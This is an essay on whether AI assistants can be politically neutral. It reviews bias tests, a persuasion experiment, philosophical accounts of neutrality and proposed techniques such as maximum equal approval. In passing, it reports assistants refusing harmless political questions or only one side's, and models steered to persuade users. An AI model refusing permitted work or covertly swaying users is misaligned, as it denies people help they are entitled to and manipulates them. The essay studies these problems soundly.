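The country is one likely cause. GPT-5.5 supported a single-payer healthcare system, in which the government pays for everyone's care. This is a left-wing position in the United States, but Sweden has long had tax-funded healthcare. Bruinsma and colleagues note that all the models in a similarly designed American study leaned towards the Democrats, and suggest that Sweden's more left-leaning politics partly explains the difference.

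Answer length probably also matters, since a speech or policy brief has room for objections that a 30-word answer may omit. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini gave both sides more often in 30 words than its older version did in longer Swedish texts.

The effect of the task is clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was mostly neutral on 29% of the Swedish proposals but answered 80% of real users' questions neutrally. Many of the Swedish tasks called for persuasive writing, while the users' questions, originally put to ChatGPT, were often about subjects such as history and international relations. The judging also differed, since one model labelled the Swedish texts, while at least two of three judges had to agree on the answers to users' questions.

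These explanations are plausible, but the tests differ in too many ways to show how much each one matters. Researchers could find out by changing one thing at a time, for example by repeating the Post's questions with a 300-word limit.

### Do users change their minds?

Aldahoul and colleagues examined whether slanted answers influence people, which none of these tests measures. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis before running an experiment with 1,523 Americans. Each participant considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned the participant to discuss it with a model for three minutes or to have no conversation. The participant then chose "Support" or "Oppose".

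Some of the models had instructions to argue for one side. Others had instructions only to stay on topic, but had leaned towards one side in the researchers' earlier measurements. Another model had instructions to present both sides.

Across steered and unsteered conversations combined, participants moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's side. Steering a model to argue for a side added 10.6 points compared with leaving it unsteered. The estimated shift for unsteered models was −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The overall shift therefore comes from the steered conversations, and would have been larger if the researchers had steered a larger share of the conversations.

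Earlier experiments did find effects. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Jakesch and co-authors (2023) and Williams-Ceci and co-authors (2026) as evidence that opinionated or biased suggestions can shift users' attitudes, sometimes without their noticing. According to Aldahoul and colleagues, previous experiments on persuasion by language models took place in explicitly persuasive contexts. Those experiments resemble the steered conversations more than the unsteered ones, so their results are compatible with the new one. A writing assistant may also influence people differently from a chatbot, since a user who accepts a suggested sentence makes it part of her own argument.

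The experiment detected no effect from unsteered models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.17 for the odds ratio. That is roughly −1.8 to +1.4 percentage points if converted at the same rate as the study's other results. Djourelova found an effect of 0.8 points when the Associated Press dropped "illegal immigrant". This experiment could have missed an effect of that size, which would amount to 80,000 people among ten million users.

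The experiment also measured opinions immediately after three minutes of conversation, so it cannot show how consulting the same assistant about politics for years affects someone.

### What a buyer can infer from a good score

A good score is evidence that a model avoids the particular fault being tested, under the conditions of that test. From Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 94% for even-handedness, a city council's housing office can infer that the model usually gave both sides comparable help with American political topics. The score doesn't show that the model favors neither side when nobody asks it to argue for one, or that its claims about rent control are accurate.

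The council's assistant may also have different system instructions from the ones Anthropic used in its test, and one added sentence about supporting tenants could change the result.

An overall score also does not show which topics the failures are on. A model that scores 94% on 1,350 pairs fails about 81 of them. If those failures were scattered across the test's 150 topics, they would matter little to most buyers. But there are only nine pairs per topic on average, so the failures could be every pair on nine topics. If housing were one of the nine, the model would be a poor choice for this office, and a buyer can find this out only from results by topic.

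The smaller the test, the more chance can affect the result. If Gemini gave both sides in 28 of 30 answers, and the questions were a random sample of the policy questions people ask, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 98%. The questions were probably not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Good results on several different tests are stronger evidence of neutrality than one excellent result. Gemini models came first or second in every table row that includes them, and American users also rated them the most neutral. The tests used different versions of Gemini, but they also used different tasks, countries and judges, so one favourable test design is unlikely to explain all the results.

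The housing office would learn more from a small test of its own. It could write matched requests from tenants and landlords, run them with its own system instructions, and have people from both groups compare the answers without seeing which request each one came from. It would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. Some suppliers change a model without changing its name, which is why Bruinsma and colleagues recorded the dates they collected their texts.

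## Deciding whether an unattainable ideal should still guide the work

No test score can show that a model is completely neutral, and the argument from tolerance implies that no model could be. A developer might conclude that pursuing neutrality is pointless and train its preferred values into the model. The developer could instead keep neutrality as a regulative ideal, a goal that guides people although they can never fully reach it.

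### Kant's wise man

Immanuel Kant described goals of this kind in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), using the example of the perfectly wise man imagined by the Stoics. Nobody can become this man, but Kant thought people needed the idea of him to judge and reform themselves, because a concept of something complete lets them measure "the degree and the defects of the incomplete".

Kant called this use of an idea regulative, and warned against treating the idea as a description of a real thing. He compared the illusion to a reflection that seems to lie behind a mirror. Someone who knows that nothing is there can still use the mirror to see what is behind her. Similarly, a developer can ask whether each answer favours anyone without believing that a perfectly neutral answer exists.

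Kant held that an ideal must rest on definite concepts and provide rules. He contrasted it with the pictures that painters claim to have in their heads, which he thought were blurred sketches that gave no rule anyone could explain or examine. "Give matched requests equal help" is a rule, while "be fair to everybody" is closer to the painters' sketches. Neutrality can therefore guide a developer only as far as someone can turn it into rules.

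### "Not perfectly" and "not at all"

Surgeons sterilise their instruments even though they can't remove every bacterium from an operating theatre. Similarly, some assistants may be less partial than others even though none can be completely neutral.

The comparison with surgery works because surgeons can tell which of two instruments is cleaner, and a cleaner one is nearly always better. A defender of neutrality must likewise show that one assistant can be closer to neutral than another, and that being closer is an improvement.

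For the first point, Fisher and colleagues rely on Joseph Raz's 1986 remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Raz is a surprising source, because he was a leading critic of state neutrality. Wall's *The legacy of Joseph Raz* explains that Raz combined liberalism with the view that a state should actively promote good lives. Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010) reads him as arguing that states cannot even approximate neutrality.

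Raz's definition helps explain how both readings are possible. In his main sense, someone is neutral between two parties if she could affect how well they do, helps or hinders them equally, and acts as she does because the effect is equal. Help comes in degrees: an assistant that writes ten pages for one campaign and nine for the other helps them more equally than one that writes ten pages and a single page.

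But people can disagree about what counts as helping. Raz imagined a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, and asked how Uruguay, which had no dealings with either side, could stay neutral. Suppose Uruguay could supply something useful that only one of them lacked. If withholding the goods counts as hindering that country, Uruguay has to supply them to be neutral, yet most people would say that supplying them breaks its neutrality. Raz concluded that the same act can be neutral on one baseline and not on another, with no rational grounds for preferring either baseline. His remark about degrees therefore supports a claim to be closer to neutral only if the claim specifies a baseline.

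The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline should be what the warring parties could rationally expect from Uruguay. Iwasa objects that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions. An AI company has more control over expectations than Uruguay did, because it can publish its rules before an election so that every campaign knows what help to expect. The published rules provide a baseline for checking whether the company kept to them, but not for judging whether they were fair.

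### Longino on criticism

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, the philosopher of science Helen Longino suggests a way to reduce partiality without first locating a neutral point. She starts from the fact that scientists, like learning programs, need assumptions to get beyond their data. For example, a link between a hormone and aggression is evidence that the hormone causes aggression only if one assumes that hormones regulate such processes and are not just by-products of them. Social values can enter science through assumptions like this, and Longino argues that no mechanical procedure can keep them out.

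Longino therefore wants scientists to expose their assumptions to people who do not share them. She says a scientific community needs recognised places for criticism, members who change their views in response to it, and public standards that critics can appeal to. It also needs "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that people do not ignore critics for lacking status. Elsewhere, she says these exchanges must be "genuine and mutual checks" and must not simply impose one person's outlook on everyone else.

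Longino adds that a community's criticism misses the assumptions all its members share, and may even reinforce those assumptions because they survive it. Suppose a developer's 50 reviewers all judge wage policy by its effects on pay and jobs. They could carefully check every answer about the minimum wage and never notice that the answers omit freedom of contract. Adding 50 similar reviewers would not help, but one who cared about that freedom would probably notice the omission at once.

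The developer would not have to accept everything this reviewer said. According to Longino, a community can keep an assumption that a critic has shown to be uncertain, as long as the community admits the uncertainty and lowers its confidence.

Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity as Longino defines it amounts to agreement on context-dependent standards, and that her reason for wanting diversity turns out to be political. This is a serious problem for a theory of scientific knowledge, since people with very different values can agree on something false, but it is less serious for judging whether an assistant is fair. If employers and trade unionists agree that an answer treats them both fairly, the developer has much of what it wanted, although it still has to check the facts separately.

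### Which of two models is closer?

Suppose a developer scores two models from 0 to 1 on two tests, where 1 is the most neutral. The first test compares how well the models help with matched requests from opposing sides. The second checks whether they present both sides when nobody asks them to argue for one. Model A scores 0.9 on the first test and 0.4 on the second, and model B scores 0.5 and 0.8.

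| How to combine the scores | Model A | Model B | Closer to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.65 | 0.65 | Tie |
| 75% weight on matched requests | 0.775 | 0.575 | A |
| 75% weight on unprompted balance | 0.525 | 0.725 | B |
| Lower score only | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |

If w is the weight on matched requests, A's total is 0.4 + 0.5w and B's is 0.8 − 0.3w, so A is ahead whenever w is above 0.5. The test results don't determine what w should be. Someone choosing a tool for speechwriters might want a high weight, and someone choosing one for undecided voters might want a low weight. People who disagree about w may therefore disagree about which model is closer to neutral.

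The best reply is that a developer can often improve a model without deciding how much each test should count. Raising A's second score from 0.4 to 0.6 while its first stays at 0.9 brings it closer to neutral under any weighting that counts the second test at all. Phan and colleagues' consistency training raised both of their scores, but Anthropic's even-handedness instructions raised one and lowered the other, so the developer sometimes has to choose how much each test counts.

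An unattainable ideal of neutrality can't guide the work if the measures used to approach it express opposing ideas of what neutrality is. *What is Neutrality?* (2014) distinguishes exclusive neutrality, which keeps religious and cultural expression out of public life, from proportional and compensatory kinds, which include it. Suppose a city council asks an assistant to draft a calendar of public events. Exclusive neutrality would leave out every religious festival. A proportional rule might include festivals according to the number of believers, and a compensatory one might give small faiths extra space. Adding religious festivals to a calendar that has none moves it away from exclusive neutrality but could move it towards either of the others. The council has to choose one idea of neutrality before it can judge whether a change brings the calendar closer to neutral.

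Even under a single definition of neutrality, a useless change can improve the measured result. Iwasa imagines three citizens who want −4, 1 and 6 units of some good. If the state supplies 1, it is 5 units away from what two of them want and 0 from what the third wants. Iwasa points out that supplying 1,000 would be mathematically closer to neutral, although nobody wants that much. The distances would then be 1,004, 999 and 994, so the largest would be only about 1% greater than the smallest. But this is an improvement only if the distances are compared as proportions, because the difference between the largest and the smallest grows from 5 to 10.

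An assistant that gave every campaign an equally useless leaflet would have the same fault, so Phan and colleagues also scored helpfulness. Iwasa's example assumes that the state sets one amount for everybody, but developers can build an assistant that writes a sermon for a priest and an essay against religion for an atheist. The problem remains when the assistant gives everyone the same answer to a question.

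### Removing one of two slants

Moving an assistant closer to neutrality may also fail to make it better. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a related result in 1956, known as the theory of second best. *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, by Hammerton and Patra, explains it using an outcome that depends on two quantities, each with an ideal setting. If one quantity cannot reach its ideal setting, the best setting for the other may no longer be its ideal one.

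The political philosopher David Estlund calls it the "fallacy of approximation" to assume that a situation with more of an ideal's features must be better. For example, a doctor might prescribe one pill for a dangerous heart condition and another to control the first pill's severe side effects. Taking both is best, but a patient who can get only one may be better off with neither.

An assistant's slants can interact in the same way. Suppose its answers about the minimum wage cite too many studies that favour a rise, a slant of +3, but describe those studies with too much doubt, a slant of −3. A reader who discounts the studies because of that doubt may end up with a balanced impression. If the developer corrects only the excessive doubt, the same reader gets a slant of +3.

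Two simple formulas can describe the harm done by slants a and b. It might be (a + b)² if both affect the same reader, and a² + b² if they affect different readers.

| Slants | Harm if both affect the same reader | Harm if they affect different readers |
|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 0 | 18 |
| +3 and 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer cannot change the slant of +3, the best value for the other slant is −3 under the first formula and 0 under the second. Hammerton and Patra note that the theorem does not apply when each quantity contributes to the result separately, as in the second formula.

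So it matters which topics the slants are on. The models that looked moderate because they were liberal on some topics and conservative on others mostly fit the second formula, at least for users who ask about one topic. A user who asks only about policing gains nothing from an opposite slant on healthcare, so correcting either slant helps the users who ask about that topic.

Getting closer to an ideal can also be worse when only a complete result has any value. Hammerton and Patra imagine a government that adds $1,000 to a pension if the saver contributes at least $1,000. A saver who contributes $900 because it is close to the target gets nothing from the government. A voter guide that covers nine of ten candidates could be worse than no guide if readers assume it is complete and never hear of the tenth.

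Hammerton and Patra think that some philosophers have read too much into the theorem. It shows only that the option closest to the ideal may not be the best, and reasoning by approximation is often legitimate. A developer can look for slants that offset each other, correct them together, and test whole answers after every change. Retesting is particularly important for language models, because training on one subject can shift their politics on others, as Graham and colleagues found.

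### What the word can hide

Even if getting closer to neutrality improves an assistant, calling it neutral can hide its developer's values. If the developer with 50 like-minded reviewers describes their standard as neutral, a critic who asks about freedom of contract seems to be requesting special treatment for her own side. She then has to prove that the standard is biased, even though the developer has never shown that it is neutral.

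The word "neutral" also leaves unclear whether the developer means neutrality of aim or of effect. *Neutrality, Political* points out that the choice between them must reflect the deeper values behind the principle of neutrality. If one company advertised a neutral assistant because it wanted users to make up their own minds, and another did so because it wanted every outlook to have an equal chance of success, a buyer could not tell the difference from the word alone.

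A defender of the regulative ideal can reply that holding it does not justify claiming that a product is neutral. Kant thought it absurd to portray the perfectly wise man in a novel, because the character's inevitable limitations would make goodness look like fiction. A company that promises a neutral assistant takes the same risk, since some users who find a slanted answer may decide that nobody can be fair. If the company instead says that it tries to treat both sides alike and lists the topics on which it failed, it invites the criticism that Longino recommends.

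The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* also separates the goal from the claim. It considers several ideals of objectivity questionable or unattainable, but says objectivity is worth defending if it is what makes science so valuable.

This reply is convincing only if companies publish their failures. A sales department would rather advertise a neutral product than list the topics on which the product is slanted, and many customers will read "designed to be neutral" as "neutral".

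### Basic rights

Neutrality may also be the wrong goal for some questions. Raz borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. Whether he stays out of it or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win. Raz concludes that acting neutrally can be unfair, and that in some circumstances there is no reason to be neutral.

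Suppose a user asks whether members of a small religion should be allowed to vote. An assistant that gave equally long arguments for and against would treat their right to vote as an open question. Most people would probably think this is wrong, even if the assistant treated every religion the same way. OpenAI already makes a similar exception to neutrality by telling its models to condemn slavery.

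A defender of neutrality can limit where it applies without giving it up. A father can stay out of his children's argument about which game to play but step in if the older child takes the younger one's coat. Similarly, an assistant can defend everyone's right to vote and still present several views on the minimum wage. Neutrality is then one goal among several, and gives way when a basic right is at stake.

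This works for the right to vote, but not for every claim about rights. Many opponents of abortion believe it violates a child's right to life, and many supporters believe banning it violates a woman's right to control her body. To apply a rule that protects basic rights here, the developer would have to decide whose claim is correct, which is the question it wanted to leave open. Protecting only rights that hardly anyone disputes would have the same weakness as the public-disagreement test, because a campaign against a right could remove that right's protection.

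A developer can also limit neutrality to certain kinds of help. Raz distinguishes comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything relevant to a conflict, from narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties would not want if there were no conflict. A country can be narrowly neutral in a war if it continues to sell food to one side, but not if it sells that side weapons. For an assistant, writing campaign leaflets is like selling weapons, while correcting spelling is like selling food.

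Raz thought narrow neutrality was not enough for a state, because disagreements about how to live involve the whole of life. Sadurski replied that many disputes are more limited, such as those over laws against obscene literature. Sadurski's view suits an assistant better, since users usually want help with a particular task. But a user who asks how she should live is raising the kind of question Raz had in mind.

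### Disclosure instead of neutrality

Some critics would replace the goal of neutrality with disclosure. Developers would state the values they trained into an assistant and stop using the word "neutral". Longino's work supports part of this, because she wants people to stop asking whether social values play a role in science and ask "which values and whose values". In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that giving up the value-free ideal would allow more open discussion of what goes into scientific judgements without destroying science's objectivity.

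A developer could announce, for example, that its assistant judges economic policies mainly by their effects on pay and jobs, treats abortion as an open question and always condemns slavery. Outsiders could check these statements against the assistant's answers, and people with other values could look for another product. A company that claims complete neutrality can't offer this, because its claim is false.

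Disclosure could also appear in the answers. Fisher and colleagues discuss labelling a biased answer as biased, with a score or a short explanation. Users can still read the answer and judge it for themselves, but the label does not remove any harm the answer does. They also warn that a model asked to find its own bias might amplify it. As of 2025, they knew of no classifier designed specifically to evaluate political bias.

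A developer that chooses disclosure can reveal only the values it knows about. The 50 reviewers could not have listed their neglect of freedom of contract, so a developer needs outside critics as much for disclosure as for neutrality. Disclosure may also require a reference point, because labeling an answer "left-leaning" implies some idea of what a neutral answer would be. Neutrality then serves as a standard to measure against, which is the role Kant gave to ideals. A developer could avoid needing this standard by publishing its rules and sample answers without a score, but readers would find it harder to compare products.

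The two approaches would lead a developer to act differently in several situations:

| Situation | With neutrality as the ideal | With disclosure instead |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the product | Say that it aims to treat sides alike, and publish the failures | Say which values it follows |
| The assistant writes better leaflets for a higher minimum wage than for a lower one | Treat this as a fault and retrain the model | Publish the result, and retrain only if it conflicts with the stated values |
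| A critic finds an unnoticed assumption | Ask whether it favours a side, and reduce the effect if possible | Add it to the published list |
| A user asks for the assistant's opinion on a contested question | Explain the main views | Give an opinion and label it |

A developer could combine much of this, since publishing values makes unequal treatment easier to find. The real disagreement is about whether a slant is still a fault once everyone knows about it. Disclosure may be enough for a product that people choose because of its politics, such as the assistant that Gab says it built on conservative principles. It is not enough for a tenant who has to use a city council's housing assistant, because she has no alternative even if the council tells her that its advice favours landlords.

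## Choosing an approximation of neutrality

A developer that wants to treat the tenant and her landlord alike, and knows it can't do so perfectly, has to choose a method for getting close. Some methods apply to a single answer and others to every assistant on the market. Some conflict, so a developer can't adopt them all.

### Eight techniques

Fisher and colleagues sort their eight techniques by whether they apply to one answer, a whole system or the market. The examples here are responses to the question of whether to raise the minimum wage.

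| Technique | Definition | Example | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One answer** | | | | |
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | "I can't help with that." | The user learns nothing | It refuses harmless questions, or only one side's |
| Avoidance | It gives related information instead of an answer | "A minimum wage is the lowest pay the law allows." | The user's question stays open | The chosen fact hints at an answer |
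| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | "Supporters say… Opponents say…" | Long answers | A weak view looks as credible as a strong one |
| Output transparency | It answers and labels the bias | "Yes. This is a left-leaning view." | The slant still reaches the user | The label is wrong |
| **One system** | | | | |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and matched topics alike | The same reply in Texas and California | No personal advice | Everyone gets the same slant |
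| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own views | A union official reads the case for a rise, a café owner the case against | Less contact with opposing views | It reinforces users' mistakes |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | "This model leans left on wages." | Users who know of a bias can still be swayed by it | The developer misses some biases |
| **The market** | | | | |
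| Neutrality through diversity | Assistants with different slants compete | One argues for a rise, another against | Users have to compare several | Most assistants lean the same way |

Uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other, since uniform neutrality requires the same answer for the union official and the café owner, and reflective neutrality requires different ones. Reflective neutrality is neutral in procedure because it applies one rule to everybody, which is to agree with whoever is asking. The name comes from therapists who repeat a patient's thoughts back to them, which can help people understand their own feelings. But repeating people's views back to them teaches them little about wages, so reflective neutrality doesn't help a café owner who wants to find out whether she is wrong.

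Fisher and colleagues count models as diverse if the variance between their answers exceeds some threshold, but models that all lean the same way can pass this test. Suppose the five assistants in a market have slants of −9, −7, −5, −3 and −1, where negative numbers are left-wing. The variance is 8, although every assistant leans left. A balanced market with slants of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 has a variance of only 4.5. With a threshold of 5, the left-leaning market would pass and the balanced one would fail, so a regulator would also have to check where the middle of the market lies.

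For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label". It could give separate results for economic and social issues, describe the training data, and say who built and tested the model. Because biases differ between regions, each country and language would need its own label. Fisher and colleagues do not settle who should decide what the label includes.

### Testing models from early 2025

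Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques four models used. First they decided how a model should respond to each kind of question, a choice they call subjective. GPT-4o came closest to their wishes overall:

| Questions | Response the researchers wanted | How often GPT-4o gave it |
|---|---|---|
| How to vote | A direct answer | 88.6% |
| Universal human rights | A direct answer | 64.6% |
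| Harmful political requests | Refusal | 100% |
| Political opinions | Several views | 99.3% |
| Conspiracy theories, asked about in good faith | Several views | 82.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of the questions about universal rights and avoided another 16.7%. Llama 3.3 answered 30% of the harmful requests, and DeepSeek's R1 answered 83%. On the political opinion questions, R1 took a side without labelling it about 21% of the time, compared with 8% for Llama.

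The ranking on universal rights depends on which kind of answer the researchers wanted. If they had wanted several views there too, Claude would have scored 68.8% and GPT-4o at most 35.4%. They took these questions from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Most readers would probably want a direct answer about slavery, but the declaration also says that workers have a right to pay that gives their families a dignified life. A model that endorsed this without qualification would be close to taking a side on the minimum wage.

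GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 outputs from each set of questions, with 75% agreement. With that much disagreement, small differences between the models mean little, though it can hardly explain the gap between R1 and GPT-4o on harmful requests. All four models are now old, so the test is more useful as a method than as a guide to which model to buy.

### Equal rules that outsiders can check

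A developer can apply the same rules to every side, whichever technique it chooses. The simplest check is to swap the parties. A tester asks for the weaknesses of "the Democrats' plan to raise the minimum wage", then asks again with only the party's name changed. If the second answer is harsher, the name made the difference, because the policy is the same.

A swap can't show whether either answer is accurate, so the developer also needs a standard of evidence, preferably one it sets before it knows which side will benefit. For example, it could tell the assistant to call an effect established only if three independent research teams have found it, whether the effect is higher pay or lost jobs. Someone still has to choose the number three, but both sides have to meet the same standard.

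The developer can then publish its rules and invite objections from people with differing politics. Some will object that a rule makes the assistant less useful. In 1949 the United States began requiring licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe that this rule, the Fairness Doctrine, led stations to avoid controversy. An assistant could likewise satisfy a rule to present both sides by saying very little about disputed topics.

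### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Wikipedia's volunteers often disagree about politics, and they have used rules like these for more than twenty years. An early version of its neutral point of view policy advised editors to "write about what people believe, rather than what is so". An editor can't settle whether abortion is wrong, but she can find out what Catholic bishops say about it, and someone who disagrees with the bishops can check whether she has reported them correctly.

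Following this advice literally would mean treating the shape of the earth as a matter of opinion. Wikipedia now tells editors to state uncontested facts plainly, attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. The views of tiny minorities generally appear only in articles about those views, so the main article on the earth doesn't discuss people who think it is flat.

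Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, objects to this change. His 2002 draft told editors not to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct", and he thinks readers should be unable to tell which side an article's writers are on. He has a point, because somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and a view found mainly in the rejected ones almost disappears. But under his rule, an article could hardly say that vaccines don't cause autism while people still argued about it.

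Wikipedia's best protection against bias may be that people with different politics can see and change the same text. Research suggests that articles with many editors of opposing views are at least as neutral as similar sources, while articles with few or like-minded editors are more likely to reflect those editors' bias. An AI developer can copy Wikipedia's rules but not this process, because people can argue about an article for years, whereas an assistant writes a new, private text for each user in seconds. A developer can probably get closest by publishing large samples of answers and having people with opposing politics criticise them.

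### Maximum equal approval

The test in Wikipedia's policy is whether the main participants in a dispute could agree that an article presents their views accurately. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes to find out by asking the participants.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, first rejects a simpler definition, that a neutral assistant is one that changes nobody's mind. A developer could train for this by penalising a model whenever a conversation changed how people planned to vote. But the model might then learn to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind, or even to lie. Stray thinks that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

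He proposes instead that an assistant should by default give the answer with "maximum equal approval", meaning that the same percentage of each side approves of it and that percentage is as high as possible. A person approves of an answer if she thinks it fairly represents her view, among others, even if she would rather read a different answer.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a rule with two steps. The developer first discards any answer that another one beats, meaning that the other answer does better with one group and at least as well with the other. From those left, it picks the answer with the smallest gap between the groups. Suppose supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage judge three answers:

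| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap | Overall approval if 75% of people are supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 70% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Both groups prefer B to C, so B beats C. Neither A nor B beats the other, so the rule uses the gap to choose between them and selects B. B and C have the same gap, so without the first step a developer could pick C, even though both groups like it less than B.

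Choosing B over A involves a value judgement. If the groups are the same size, A and B have the same overall approval, and if supporters are in the majority, A has more. The rule gives each group equal weight whatever its size. It would also rank an answer with 61% approval on both sides above one with 95% and 60%, although approval falls by 34 points in one group and rises by only one point in the other.

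### Which groups count

The rule gives a different result if the developer recognises a third group, people who want no minimum wage at all. Suppose only 10% of them approve of A or B, but 45% approve of C, which explains their view. The gap between the highest and lowest approval is now 70 points for A, 50 for B and 5 for C, so the rule selects C. Adding a group to the list of sides changed the result, even though nobody changed their mind about any answer.

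Stray accepts that only significant positions can count, meaning those that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. He thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five groups. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. If 25% of people want no minimum wage, the method guarantees them a place when k is 4 but not when it is 3, and a survey can't be used to determine which k is correct.

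Stray's standard weighs views by how many people hold them, whereas Wikipedia weighs them by their support in reliable sources. If a quarter of the public holds a view that hardly any published research supports, Stray's standard includes it, but Wikipedia gives it little space. Stray justifies his choice by the equal dignity of the people who hold each view rather than the quality of their arguments. But a campaign could exploit his standard by making its position look more popular than it is. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025) adds that people with better access to developers could have more influence over what counts as neutral.

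Equal approval may also be unfair if one side has much more power. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities are often the weaker side, and that the rule favours them by ignoring the size of each group. This reply works less well for the minimum wage, where large employers are few but powerful. Their stronger reply is that people often disagree about which side has more power, so a developer that tried to compensate for the imbalance would first have to take a side in that disagreement.

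### Can opponents approve of the same answer?

To find out, Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans judge answers on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. The questions came from Reddit, and many were hostile to one side. Participants rated their approval on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
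|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph of the same length. Both sides liked them nearly as much as answers that argued only for their own side. Grok's usual answers had an equally small gap, but both sides liked them less, so they are a real example of answer C in the two-group case.

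Some issues were harder than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant rejected the idea of balance on school vouchers because they thought the other side was wrong.

Approval is an imperfect measure of fairness. On average, participants rated the balanced answers no fairer than one-sided answers that agreed with them. People therefore can't be relied on to notice when an answer favours their side, so the rule works only because their opponents must also approve.

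Approval doesn't show that an answer is true either. Stray and colleagues expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave testing this to future research. Until that is done, a developer still needs a separate standard of evidence.

### One question about the minimum wage

One of the questions in the study was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" The researchers classed it as opposed to the rise. Suppose a developer wants its assistant to answer it as neutrally as possible, and starts with this draft:

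"Workers who now earn less than $15 an hour would earn more if they kept their jobs and hours. Supporters say this would help people who struggle to afford rent and food. Opponents say some employers would cut jobs or raise prices."

A reviewer points out that the draft omits freedom of contract, so the developer adds, "Others think employers and workers should be free to agree their own terms." Another reviewer wants a sentence about having unions and employers settle pay industry by industry. The developer decides this is too far from the question.

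The developer then asks the assistant how a $15 minimum wage would harm anyone. The reply begins, "Workers would lose their jobs." This is not a fair match because it opens with a prediction, while the first answer opened with something that follows from the law. A closer match would be, "Employers who pay less than $15 now would have higher wage bills if they kept the same staff and hours." The developer revises the instructions and surveys both sides.

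The procedure has improved the answer, but each step has required a value judgement:

| Step | Decision | Value judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the question | Treat it as contested | Which disagreements deserve several views |
| Choose a technique | Present views instead of refusing | Informing the user matters more than the risk of influencing her |
| List the sides | Include freedom of contract but not industry-wide bargaining | Whose view is significant enough |
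| Set the standard of evidence | Ask for three independent findings before calling an effect established | How bad a false claim is compared with a missing one |
| Write the answer | Begin with the workers who would gain | What the user most needs to know |
| Swap the question | Match workers' pay with employers' costs | Which gains and losses are comparable |
| Survey both sides | Choose the answer with the highest equal approval | Each side counts equally, whatever its size |
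| Invite objections | Accept one reviewer's and reject another's | Whose criticism is a reason to change the answer |

Some of these judgements matter more than others. Few people on either side would mind that the answer begins with the workers who gain, because that is what the user asked about. The choice of which sides to include is more serious, because someone who wants industry-wide bargaining will not find her view in the answer, and the survey won't show this unless it includes people like her.

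The answer may also change people's minds. After reading Gemini's reply to a question about the minimum wage, one participant in the study wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well." Stray's standard allows this influence, provided that supporters of raising the minimum wage also thought the reply represented them fairly. A developer that defined neutrality as having no influence would have to count the reply as a failure.

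### What an honest claim would say

A company that had done all this could still not truthfully call its assistant neutral without qualification. It could, however, publish a statement like this one, in which the figures are invented:

"Our assistant is not value neutral. On American economic policy, we try to represent supporters and opponents equally well. In June, we showed its answers about a $15 minimum wage to 400 people on each side, and 66% of supporters and 61% of opponents said the answers represented them fairly. On abortion, the figures were 58% and 41%, which we consider a failure. We chose which sides to include, did not survey people who want no minimum wage, and tested only in English. We have published our rules, questions and answers, along with the objections we rejected."

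With this statement, a trade union or an employers' federation could repeat the survey, and someone who opposes having a minimum wage would know that the company had not asked people like him.
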